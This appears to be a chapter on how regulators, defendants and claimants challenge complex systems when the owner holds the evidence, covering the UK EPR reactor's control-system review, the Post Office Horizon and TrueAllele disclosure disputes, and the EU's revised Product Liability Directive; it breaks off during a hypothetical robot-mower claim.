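In April 2009, British nuclear inspectors told the designers of the UK EPR that its control and protection systems were not independent enough, and the designers changed the design. Unlike the FAA, which had learned too little about MCAS and too late, the inspectors had the relevant documents and plenty of time, because nobody had begun to build the reactor in Britain.

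The UK EPR was a British version of a large pressurised water reactor from the French companies EDF and AREVA. The inspectors worked for the Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In April 2011 HSE turned the directorate into an agency, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the Energy Act 2013 made ONR an independent body.

### The company makes the case and pays for the review

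A company needs a licence to run a reactor in Britain, and the licensee has primary responsibility for safety. It can hire contractors but cannot pass that responsibility to them. ONR's specialist inspectors judge the licensee's safety case against published principles. ONR also publishes its inspectors' guides, partly so that companies know what it expects. Publishing these documents partly serves the purpose of the opening stage of a critical discussion, because both sides know the rules before they start to argue.

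ONR recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, so a designer pays for the inspectors who criticise its work and for any contractors ONR hires. The companies cannot choose their inspectors or switch to another regulator, which reduces the risk that ONR will go easy on them because they pay it. Cost recovery also makes it easier to add specialists for a big assessment, since taxpayers do not have to fund them.

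Designers can have a reactor design reviewed before construction starts. The UK Government's *GDA entry guidance* describes this process, Generic Design Assessment, in which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency assess whether companies could build, run and dismantle reactors of that design in Great Britain to the required standards. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. For the UK EPR, the inspectors examined the designers' claims first, then the supporting arguments, and then samples of the evidence.

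### Intelligent customers

ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines an intelligent customer as an organisation that knows when it needs outside work, can specify and supervise that work, and can judge the result before accepting it. This duty falls first on licensees. A licensee that hires a contractor to prepare a safety case need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself, but it must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge the contractor and make sure the contractor used the right data. According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod project team did not meet this standard.

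A licensee may also know less about its reactor than the designer does. ONR accepts that the designer holds much of the knowledge before construction, but it expects the licensee to take it over in stages. It tells inspectors to regard the designer as an outside resource, however long the two companies work together.

A regulator that hires outside experts still needs enough expertise of its own to tell whether their findings are right. HSE hired a technical support contractor to review the UK EPR's control systems but kept the final judgement for itself. According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, the inspector specified the contractor's work and reviewed it before putting any questions to the designers. In an initial assessment, the inspector had also found the main weaknesses, which the contractor's detailed review then confirmed.

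### A one-in-a-billion claim

A reactor's control systems run it in normal conditions, and its safety systems take over when something goes wrong, for example by shutting it down. The UK EPR's main protection system ran on the Teleperm XS computer platform. A second platform, the Siemens SPPA-T2000, handled much of the ordinary control and also provided backup protection.

EDF and AREVA put the chance that the first platform would fail when needed at 1 in 100,000, and the chance for the second at 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these figures gives a 1-in-a-billion chance that both would fail, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in every 100 failures of the first platform had a cause that also disabled the second, both would fail once in 10 million demands, 100 times as often.

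HSE set out its doubts in a letter to the designers, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). The same company had originally developed both platforms, and there were many connections between them. Less important systems could also send instructions to the protection system, whereas British practice was usually to allow signals only out of it. HSE also objected that the control room had no manual controls or displays of the highest safety class.

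The inspectors did not believe the individual figures either. Nuclear standards did not normally allow a claimed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for a computer-based system. The operator of Sizewell B, an existing British plant, claimed 1 in 10,000 for its computerised protection system and 1 in 10 million for that system combined with a non-computerised backup. EDF and AREVA were relying on two computer systems, yet claimed a combined probability 100 times lower.

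The number of tests needed to support a reliability claim helps explain the limit. EDF and AREVA later planned 46,500 statistical tests on one of the protection system's four divisions. A system that failed once in 10,000 demands would have about a 1% chance of passing them all, so a clean result would be good evidence that the true failure rate was lower. Equally good evidence for the original claim of 1 in 100,000 would take ten times as many tests. In either case, the tests would have to resemble real emergencies.

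HSE wrote that EDF and AREVA had not demonstrated that the design met HSE's principles. HSE did not claim that the two platforms would fail together, so it did not have to prove that they would. It warned that the issue could prevent a successful outcome of the assessment and asked for a full response by the end of August.

### What the inspectors had to know and see

The questions called for different kinds of knowledge and different documents:

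| Question | Knowledge needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Could one fault disable both platforms? | How complex computer systems fail | The design of the whole system and the history of each platform |
| Could a less important system interfere with the protection system? | The British practice of one-way signals | An account of the signals sent to the protection system |
| Are the failure rates believable? | The limits in nuclear standards and the figures for Sizewell B | The figures used in the designers' risk model |
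| Would the reactor still be safe enough with more modest figures? | HSE's limits on risk | A rerun of the risk model with different figures |
| Could the designers add a backup without computers? | Which other reactors had one | Information about foreign designs |

A clever outsider with the published standards could have questioned the failure rates if given the figures, but only the designers, EDF and AREVA, could easily rerun the risk model. They reran it with more credible failure rates and gave HSE the result, even though the estimated risk came close to HSE's limits or exceeded them. Boeing had kept its unfavourable simulator result in internal documents. EDF and AREVA had a stronger reason to be open than Boeing did, because they could not build in Britain without the regulator's agreement and the inspectors understood the model well enough to notice a gap.

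HSE argued that a hardware backup must be reasonably practicable because Olkiluoto 3, an EPR under construction in Finland, already had one. The comparison shows that designers could build such a system, but not that the extra safety was worth the cost, a question that was later disputed.

### Three regulators, one design

The Finnish regulator, STUK, had first raised questions about the control systems in December 2008, and the French regulator, ASN, followed in October 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. HSE had sent ASN a copy of its April letter and planned to share it with the Finnish and American regulators.

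The three European regulators then made their objection public in HSE, ASN and STUK's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), issued on 2 November. They said the original design did not comply with the principle of independence. Under this principle, a safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail along with it, but the two kinds of system were too closely connected to rule that out. Areva replied that nobody had questioned the EPR's actual safety. This was a weak defence because the companies had to prove that the reactor was safe.

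The three regulators' agreement was good evidence of a real problem by Goldman's test, because each had its own staff and could have disagreed. It was weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would have been, because the regulators had exchanged views. But cooperation gave each of them more experts to consult and made it harder for the companies to dismiss the objection as peculiar to one country.

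The timing suited Britain best because its reactor was still being designed, so changes were easier to make than in Finland and France, where construction was already at an advanced stage.

### A backup without computers

EDF and AREVA agreed to let networked signals travel only outwards from the protection system, with any exceptions to be justified one by one. They added displays and manual controls of the highest safety class, and a third protection system that did not rely on computers. They also made more modest claims for the two computer platforms:

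| System | Original chance of failure when needed | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | None in the design | 1 in 1,000 |

The three revised figures also multiply to 1 in a billion, the figure that HSE had disputed. But the designers no longer claimed more for a computer system than the standards normally allowed, and a software fault shared by the two platforms should leave the third system working. Multiplying the figures is still valid only if the systems fail independently, so ONR required the designers to justify the figures for the systems in combination as well as separately.

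HSE closed the issue in November 2010 and moved the unfinished points to a lower level of concern. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* quotes HSE praising the two companies' "high quality work". Areva's reactor chief, Philippe Knoche, welcomed the closure of what he called the only main issue with the design.

HSE had itself suggested a hardware backup. Its inspectors' later questions suggest that they still examined it critically, despite the risk of favouring their own idea. In ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the inspector describes a concern that operators could see the backup's status only if a computerised display was working, a possibility that a general reader of safety cases would probably have missed. The designers confirmed that a non-computerised panel would also show the status.

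EDF and AREVA also began to find improvements themselves. One was an extra signal to protect the reactor if it lost its normal water supply while the main protection system had failed. According to ONR, the inspector who assessed the reactor's response to faults thought this and similar changes would significantly improve the design. Strong challenge can therefore help even where the challenger hasn't pointed to a specific fault, if it makes the proponent look harder.

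### Evidence that did not exist yet

The inspectors still worked from samples because, as ONR explains, it is seldom necessary or possible to assess a whole safety case. In Milgrom's model the seller picks which results a busy buyer sees, but ONR's inspectors planned their own samples and aimed them at likely weaknesses, so finding no problems was much better evidence than if those making the safety case had chosen the samples.

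Some of the evidence did not exist because EDF and AREVA had not finished the detailed design, so they offered samples of software from Flamanville 3, the EPR under construction in France. Other documents arrived too late for the main assessment. The inspectors also believed that parts of the SPPA-T2000 platform were obsolete and that the designers would need a newer version.

The biggest gap concerned the new backup, whose detailed design the parties had agreed to leave out of the assessment. ONR therefore could not yet confirm that the backup differed enough from the computer systems. The designers had also chosen another AREVA company, AREVA TA, to supply it. HSE had objected to the common origin of the first two platforms, so this choice is a reason to look for a shared fault, though it does not make one likely.

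ONR issued its Design Acceptance Confirmation in 2012 with a list of findings for the future licensee to resolve. The licensee had to settle some of them before safety equipment arrived on site, and had to complete the statistical tests on the protection system before raising the reactor's power. Unlike the FAA with the 737 MAX, ONR supervised the work on its unanswered questions itself and set deadlines that left time to act on the answers.

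### A small pool of experts

All this depends on people who understand both nuclear safety and complex software. ONR (2025) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-appointed group that was mostly critical of British nuclear regulation, noted in its interim report that the country's regulators are widely regarded as experts in their field. But the regulators' own staff did not cover the whole workload, and HSE and ONR used the same contractor on the UK EPR's control systems until the end of the assessment. *Provision of Control and Instrumentation Technical Support to UK HPR1000 GDA* shows that ONR again sought outside help in the same field for the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design whose assessment began in 2017. Hiring contractors is a sensible way to handle a temporary peak in work, but the repeated need for the same skill suggests that it is scarce.

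Recruitment and pay matter here because ONR has to compete with the companies it regulates for engineers who can both design protection systems and find flaws in them. Cost recovery lets ONR pass on much of the expense of higher salaries, but it does not increase the supply of engineers. ONR tells licensees to identify the roles that depend on one specialist or on scarce contractors and to plan for losing those people, which is equally good advice for a regulator.

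The two sides also turned to the same source for some of their research, the Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum. HSE planned to use the forum's work on how to justify automatically generated code, and EDF and AREVA consulted other research from the forum when they planned checks of their software. Sharing good methods saves effort, but if a method can't detect a certain kind of fault, the proponent and the challenger may both miss it.

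A contractor who works for the regulator this year may hope to work for a designer next year. EDF, for example, was behind both the UK EPR and, with Chinese partners, the UK HPR1000. As a safeguard, HSE raised every formal question and made every judgement itself. This prevented a contractor from approving a weak design, but it protected less against one who left a concern out of a report. HSE's inspector could catch such an omission only if they knew the subject well enough to expect the missing point, which is a good reason for a regulator to keep some experts of its own.

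### The price of a strong challenger

EDF is building two EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In January 2024 the developer announced further delays and higher costs and said, in a newsletter quoted by ONR, that it had made 7,000 design changes and used 35% more steel to meet British regulations. ONR replied in its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024) that in 2012 there had been only a small number of significant changes to suit British rules. It argued that later changes also reflected the Fukushima accident, international expectations and experience with other EPRs. After The Times repeated the claim that ONR had forced the 7,000 changes, ONR (2024) announced a detailed analysis of where they came from. Neither side is neutral, since the developer had to explain an overspend and ONR had to defend its record.

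The non-computerised backup is a clearer example because the designers added it in response to the inspectors. BEC Business Cluster's *Hinkley Point C* describes it as very expensive to design, develop and test. Soft Machines' *Ownership, Control, National capability*, a blog essay, says that the French authorities had not required the extra control systems at Flamanville, and that these systems added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost of Hinkley Point C. The figure is second-hand, but a cost of that order makes it reasonable to ask whether the backup was worth it.

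Suppose that a reactor needs its protection systems once a year for 60 years, and that an accident would cost £100 billion if both computer platforms failed when needed. At the revised failure rates, independent platforms would both fail in one demand out of a million. The expected damage over 60 years would then be about £6 million, far less than the backup cost. But if every fault that disabled the main platform also disabled the other, both would fail in one demand out of 10,000, and the expected damage would be about £600 million. The demand rate and accident cost are invented, so this example proves nothing about Hinkley Point C, but it illustrates how heavily the value of the backup depends on the platforms' independence, which the designers had failed to demonstrate.

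The critics' best argument comes from the joint statement, in which the three regulators accepted that different countries might choose different backup arrangements and still reach equally high levels of safety. If so, a cheaper solution might also have satisfied the British inspectors. HSE was right to demand an answer to its question, but the solution the designers chose may not have been the best value.

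The Taskforce was chaired by John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, and the government had asked it to speed up the approval of reactors. Its final report in November 2025 made 47 recommendations. World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* quotes its broader finding of a "systemic failure" involving regulators, government and industry, and its criticism of growing complexity and risk aversion. The Taskforce also proposed a single Commission for Nuclear Regulation, according to Linklaters' *UK Nuclear Regulatory Reform*.

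Much of this criticism concerns duplication and delay, which a regulator could reduce without scrutinising reactor designs less closely. Soft Machines reports that protecting fish at Hinkley Point C's cooling-water intake cost £700 million, and less thorough reactor inspections would not have reduced that cost. Even the Nuclear Industry Association, in its *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report*, called British standards "world renowned" while complaining of costly and bureaucratic processes.

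In March 2026 the government accepted all the recommendations. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister, Shanks (2026), agreed that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" but promised to maintain high safety standards. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the plan immediately gives each nuclear project one lead regulator, and that the government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

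ONR has not resisted the criticism. When the final report appeared, ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove "any unnecessary burden" while maintaining rigorous standards. ONR (2026) also welcomed the government's response and said it fully understood national priorities such as economic growth and energy security. It may agree with much of the criticism. But a regulator whose government has called the system overly cautious may also hesitate to raise an issue that could stop a project, even if its legal powers are unchanged. Japan's commissioners felt similar pressure from a political timetable.

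ONR and the companies that operate nuclear sites have since agreed to simplify the structure of safety cases. According to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026), new methods should be fully in place by mid-2027. Shorter safety cases could make a challenger's work easier, as Haddon-Cave argued after the loss of the Nimrod. They would make it harder if companies left out the system designs and failure rates that inspectors used in 2009.

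## Software on trial in the Post Office and TrueAllele cases

ONR could delay a reactor until its designers answered, but a person accused of a crime on computer evidence has no such power over the company that owns the system. She has to persuade a judge to make the company answer, and the judge may first ask why she thinks anything is wrong.

Many defendants have faced this problem with Horizon, the accounting software of Britain's Post Office, and with TrueAllele, an American program that analyses DNA. The claim in these disputes was that a program had given a reliable result about a particular person, whereas a safety case claims that a system will be safe enough to operate. But the argument has the same form, because one side relies on the software and the other must find its faults without the code, the test results or the fault records. The critical questions are also similar, such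 as which faults the makers already knew about and whether their tests resembled the case at hand.

### The presumption that the computer was right

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less than that, the Post Office could demand the difference from the sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself for theft or false accounting.

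Until 2000, a party that relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this rule without replacing it. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for raising this doubt is low in principle.

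The bar for rebutting the presumption that a computer was working properly is low only for someone who has evidence. A sub-postmaster could say that she had taken nothing and could not explain the shortfall, but a thief might say the same. The best evidence for telling them apart was in Horizon's fault records, which she did not have. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker said the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases.

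The presumption that computers work correctly can be true in general and still mislead a court. Suppose that in one month 10,000 branches balance their books, Horizon wrongly shows money missing at one of them, and three sub-postmasters steal. Horizon would be right 99.99% of the time, but courts would see only the four shortfalls, and the presumption would be wrong in one of those four cases.

### What the Post Office did not disclose

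Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a log of known errors. Sub-postmasters on trial could not consult it, and the Post Office at first resisted giving it to the 555 sub-postmasters who later sued together. As a group, they could share the cost of lawyers and computer experts, which few of them could have afforded alone.

The two sides agreed that the High Court should decide how reliable Horizon was, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, handed down on 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects. An appendix to the judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists them with the years in which they occurred.

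In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the prosecutions had been an abuse of process. The Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew, although English prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. The presumption made this breach easier to hide, because the Post Office seldom had to prove that Horizon worked, but it was not the only cause of the injustice. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* counts more than 900 wrongful prosecutions and says that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute.

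The presumption still applies. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, and said changing it would put more onus on the party supplying the digital evidence. In the Lords debate of February 2026, the same speaker asked the minister what had come of the request. In September 2026 the ministry's web page still showed no outcome.

Almost every criminal case now includes digital material, so proving that every phone and till worked would slow down ordinary trials. Thimbleby (2025), in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, argues that reform has to start from an understanding of computers and their complexity. Restoring the old rule might achieve little if a routine statement from the system's owner satisfied it. It would probably be better to make the prosecution hand over the program's fault records whenever its output is the main evidence.

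### One DNA program, two rulings

TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, interprets DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for conventional analysis. It reports a likelihood ratio:

P(DNA data if the defendant contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A high ratio is strong evidence against the defendant, provided that the program calculated it correctly.

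In 2012 prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder in Long Beach, California. A laboratory had matched his DNA to DNA from the crime scene and estimated that about one African American in 10,000 would have a matching profile. TrueAllele later put the likelihood ratio at 1.62 quintillion. Chubbs argued that the DNA was the only evidence against him, so the difference mattered. By the laboratory's estimate, about ten of every 100,000 unrelated African Americans would match by chance, while by TrueAllele's practically none would.

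The trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused to hand it over. In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. It held that the defendant, Chubbs, first had to show specifically why the code was relevant and necessary. His DNA expert had called access to the code the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it.

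The court also thought that his lawyer's understanding of TrueAllele's method weakened her claim to need the code. This is a weak argument, because a person can understand what the program should do without knowing whether the programmers made a mistake. Upturn (2020), a technology policy group, made the same point in a brief in the second case. The court's complaint about vagueness was fairer, because a software engineer could at least have said which kinds of fault to look for, even though nobody outside Cybergenetics had seen the code.

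The second defendant, Corey Pickett, had such an engineer. In 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett nearby. Conventional DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask but could not interpret the traces on the guns. TrueAllele linked him to a revolver. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered the State to give his expert access to the code, along with bug reports, change logs and other development records, under a protective order to keep them confidential.

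The New Jersey judges also required the defence to show a "particularized need". They considered whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was, how the court could protect the company's secrets and any other relevant facts. Pickett met this test largely because his expert, Nathaniel Adams, had examined the code of two similar programs and could explain what a review of TrueAllele might find. The judges decided that a court could not properly judge TrueAllele's reliability until the defence had examined it, but they did not find it unreliable.

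### What reviewers found in another program

One of the programs Adams had examined was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered disclosure of its code in 2016. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that an audit then revealed that FST left out DNA locations it treated as only weakly informative, a design choice its documentation had not shown. Two software experts told the New Jersey court that a hidden function in FST tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

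A simplified example shows how leaving out weak evidence could do this. If the locations are independent, the overall likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios at each location. Suppose all but two of the locations together give a ratio of 1,000, and the other two count slightly against the match, with ratios of 0.5 and 0.4. The full ratio is 200, but a program that leaves out those two locations would report 1,000. The medical examiner phased FST out after the disclosure.

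Not everyone agrees that reading the code was essential. The State asked the New Jersey judges to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics, it argued that testers, not code reviewers, had found the faults in FST and in STRmix, the other program Adams had examined. The makers of STRmix published a list of comments made about it in the case that they called incorrect (STRmix, 2021). If the State was right, defendants may need a working copy that they can test freely more than they need the code, though they would still need much more than a description of the method.

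### The circle of need and access

Most defendants have obtained neither. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which a party contested access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The legal test for scientific evidence seemed to make little difference. Courts refused in 12 of 13 cases under the Frye standard, which requires that the relevant scientists generally accept a method, and in three of four under the Daubert standard, which explicitly includes testability as a factor.

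These refusals are weaker evidence that the code was unnecessary than the same number of independent rulings would be. The New Jersey judges found that earlier courts had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer, and under Goldman's test, rulings that repeat one another add little further evidence. The three successful requests were among the more recent ones, and each cited errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

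Cen and colleagues call the underlying problem the privatization of proof. A private company can demand a justification for access to evidence, even though the justification depends on evidence that only the company has. Chubbs needed the code to find out whether it contained a relevant error, but he could not get it without explaining what it might reveal. A challenger who does show a need may still face the objection that the material is a trade secret.

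Pickett got out of this circle by using evidence about a different program, FST, which he had only because a court had already ordered FST's code disclosed. The first person to challenge a new kind of software has no such earlier case to draw on. A judge who orders disclosure in one case may therefore help people in later cases, a benefit that is easy to overlook when weighing one defendant's need against one company's secrets.

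### Seven advantages

Source code is only part of what a challenger lacks. Cen and colleagues identify seven sources of asymmetry, which the cases illustrate:

| Source | Why a challenger needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | To run the system on chosen inputs | A defendant may want to rerun a DNA analysis with different assumptions |
| Data | To check what a result depends on | Houston teachers could not check their computer-generated ratings, because each depended on other teachers' data |
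| Documentation | To learn what the designers decided and which faults they knew about | Pickett asked for bug reports and change logs |
| Logs | To see how the system behaved in use | Canada's immigration department deleted its case-processing spreadsheets daily |
| Expertise | To make a precise request and judge the answer | Chubbs's expert did not explain how he would use the code |
| Computing power | To repeat large tests | Few claimants could afford to retrain a large AI model |
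| Infrastructure | To search and analyse the material | The New York Times spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided, then lost search results in a deletion for which each side blames the other |

A defendant who can't see a program's code may learn as much by thoroughly testing a running copy, given good documentation and enough computing power. Judges therefore have more choices than full disclosure or none. Companies can likewise give outsiders several levels of access to their AI models.

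### Trade secrets, cost and validation studies

Cybergenetics has a legitimate interest in keeping its code secret. It spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele, and its co-founder, Mark Perlin, says that at least ten other groups have developed similar software. But that interest justifies only limiting who sees the code. Pickett's lawyers proposed an order that barred anyone with a stake in a competing product from seeing it. New Jersey's supreme court had earlier ordered a breathalyser company to disclose its code, and reviewers found significant errors.

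The terms of access can also defeat its purpose. Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert, Adams, view the code under supervision and video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Adams said he would also have been unable to run the code. He could have read the program but barely tested it, so a judge would have been wrong to count this as access.

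Perlin also argued that a review would take too long, calculating that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. But reviewers can start with the calculations that matter most and use bug reports to find likely weak points, without reading every line. A program that long can also contain many undetected mistakes.

Cost is a better objection when a request is indiscriminate. In the New York Times case, OpenAI faced nearly 500 million requests to admit particular facts. An American court dealt with a smaller version of this problem in *Zubulake*, a dispute over emails on backup tapes. The court first ordered a sample of the tapes restored to see whether restoring the rest was worth the expense, and later made the requesting party pay part of the cost.

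The producers' best argument is that published validation studies already show that the software works. The California judges accepted it, and the studies are some evidence. In slides, Cybergenetics (2022) also compares nine methods, including TrueAllele, on the Chubbs data. Their likelihood ratios range from 10,000 to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion. STRmix, a rival program, gives about 25 quadrillion, roughly one sixty-sixth of TrueAllele's figure but still overwhelming. This is useful support because STRmix was written separately, although Cybergenetics chose the comparison.

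Outside groups and experts argued that the studies have three weaknesses, in briefs that the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division summarised. Employees of Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had taken part in 35 of the 36. All 36 predated the version used in Pickett's case, and they tested relatively few samples, so they could easily have missed a rare fault. No one can check a single likelihood ratio against the truth in the way they could check a weighing scale with a known weight, so published studies can support a program's general reliability without showing that it was right about Pickett.

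Companies sometimes say they have no test results to disclose. A job applicant who sued Workday over its screening software asked for the data the company had used to check the software for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The court accepted this, according to Cen and colleagues, although the plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned statistical testing for bias. Such rulings encourage companies not to test, or to call their tests something else.

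### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test for such disputes. Suppose a sub-postmaster sues the Post Office over a shortfall and asks for every entry in Horizon's error log about faults that could change a branch's balance.

The judge first asks whether the imbalance between the parties matters. The sub-postmaster's request fails if she could prove her claim with what she already has, or could not prove it even with everything the Post Office has. She has her receipts but cannot show what Horizon did with them, so she passes the first part. For the second part, the judge should ask only whether the log could prove her claim, because nobody knows whether it would until someone reads it. Otherwise, the sub-postmaster would need the log to justify her request for it.

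Next, the judge compares her request with a baseline, the least access that would let her reproduce the basis of her claim. Here this might be the branch's transaction data for the disputed month. Her request passes if

benefit of the request / risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline / risk of the baseline.

The benefit is what she would have to spend to get equivalent access in another way. The risk is the Post Office's possible loss multiplied by its probability. With invented figures, three possible requests compare as follows:

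| Request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data (the baseline) | £20,000 | £500 | 40 |
| Error log entries | £500,000 | £10,000 | 50 |
| Complete source code | £5 million | £1 million | 5 |

The request for the logs passes the test, and a request for the complete code would fail. The claimant could always get the transaction data, because it is the baseline, which passes by definition. The test's most valuable feature is that a claimant gets some access without first having to say which fault she expects to find.

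In the last step, the Post Office may propose an alternative that serves her purpose equally well and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. For example, it could have an independent expert search the log in a secure room. A summary written by Fujitsu would not qualify, because she would again depend on the supplier's choice of what to include.

The ratios look more exact than they are. Much of the information about risk comes from the company that wants to keep its secrets. A very safe baseline can also make a reasonable request fail. For example, if releasing the transaction data carried a risk of only £100, the baseline ratio would rise to 200 and the log request would fail, although nothing about the log had changed. Judges would do better to use the formula to work out which questions to ask than to calculate with it.

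A company that values its secret above winning can also accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. The court in the Houston teachers' case reasoned similarly when it declined to order disclosure of the rating software. It said that the proper remedy for important employment decisions based on secret algorithms was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The school district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify. Criminal courts can do much the same by excluding the evidence, as Chubbs's trial judge did. If English judges had given the Post Office that choice, it would have had to open Horizon's fault records or prosecute without Horizon's figures.

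## The European Union's disclosure orders and presumptions of defect

European Union law will soon give manufacturers a similar choice in civil claims over defective products. If a manufacturer does not hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. This rule is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date forward by one day.

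Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

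The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the final draft of the same law, gives the reason for its new rules on evidence in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to the recitals, claimants often have much less access to information about a product than its manufacturer, and understand less of it. These are the conditions of access and competence. Article 9 deals mainly with access, while part of Article 10 helps claimants who have the documents but still cannot prove their case.

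### What a claimant must show to see the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant only has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The Californian judges asked more of Martell Chubbs, who had to explain specifically why he needed TrueAllele's source code. But under the directive, national law sets how specific a request must be, so a strict court could still ask a claimant to describe documents she has never seen.

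The defendant may have to compile or sort its records into a new document. A court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, if the effort is proportionate. This matters for software, because a claimant who received millions of lines of raw log data could not use them in practice.

Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and weigh the interests of everyone involved. Those interests include protecting trade secrets, but this does not automatically justify refusing disclosure. A judge can restrict who reads the documents and attends the hearings, or allow the parties to see only redacted copies. Defendants can also ask for the claimant's evidence if they show they need it for their defence.

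### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lets her meet it indirectly. It gives the defendant the right to rebut every presumption without specifying how, so the last column of this table lists likely defences:

| What has to be established | What the court presumes | What might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Other evidence that the product was safe |
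| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Proof that the product complied after all |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | Proof that the product worked properly and something else caused the damage |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Evidence of another cause |
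| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Evidence that proof was not so difficult, that the product was safe or that the damage had another cause |

The presumption for excessive difficulty is the most important one for AI. National courts often require a high degree of probability, but under this presumption the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, she must argue, but need not prove, that proof is excessively difficult, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. If she did, she could not use the presumption when the system was too hard for her to understand.

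If a manufacturer had the evidence but failed to disclose it, the product is presumed defective, even where that failure alone would not prove a defect.

### A claim over a robot mower

Suppose Anna is kneeling at a flower bed when her AI-controlled robot mower drives into her and cuts her hand. She sues the manufacturer for €50,000.

Anna first makes her claim plausible by producing her hospital records, a video of the mower driving towards her without slowing down, and news reports of similar accidents. The manufacturer does not have to prove anything yet, and the directive does not penalise it for staying silent.

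She then asks for the mower's log from that afternoon, the results of any tests with kneeling people, and other customers' complaints. The manufacturer objects that the test reports reveal how its vision software works. The judge could let only Anna's lawyers and her expert read them. If Anna also asked for the complete source code, the judge might reasonably refuse until the expert had read the test reports.

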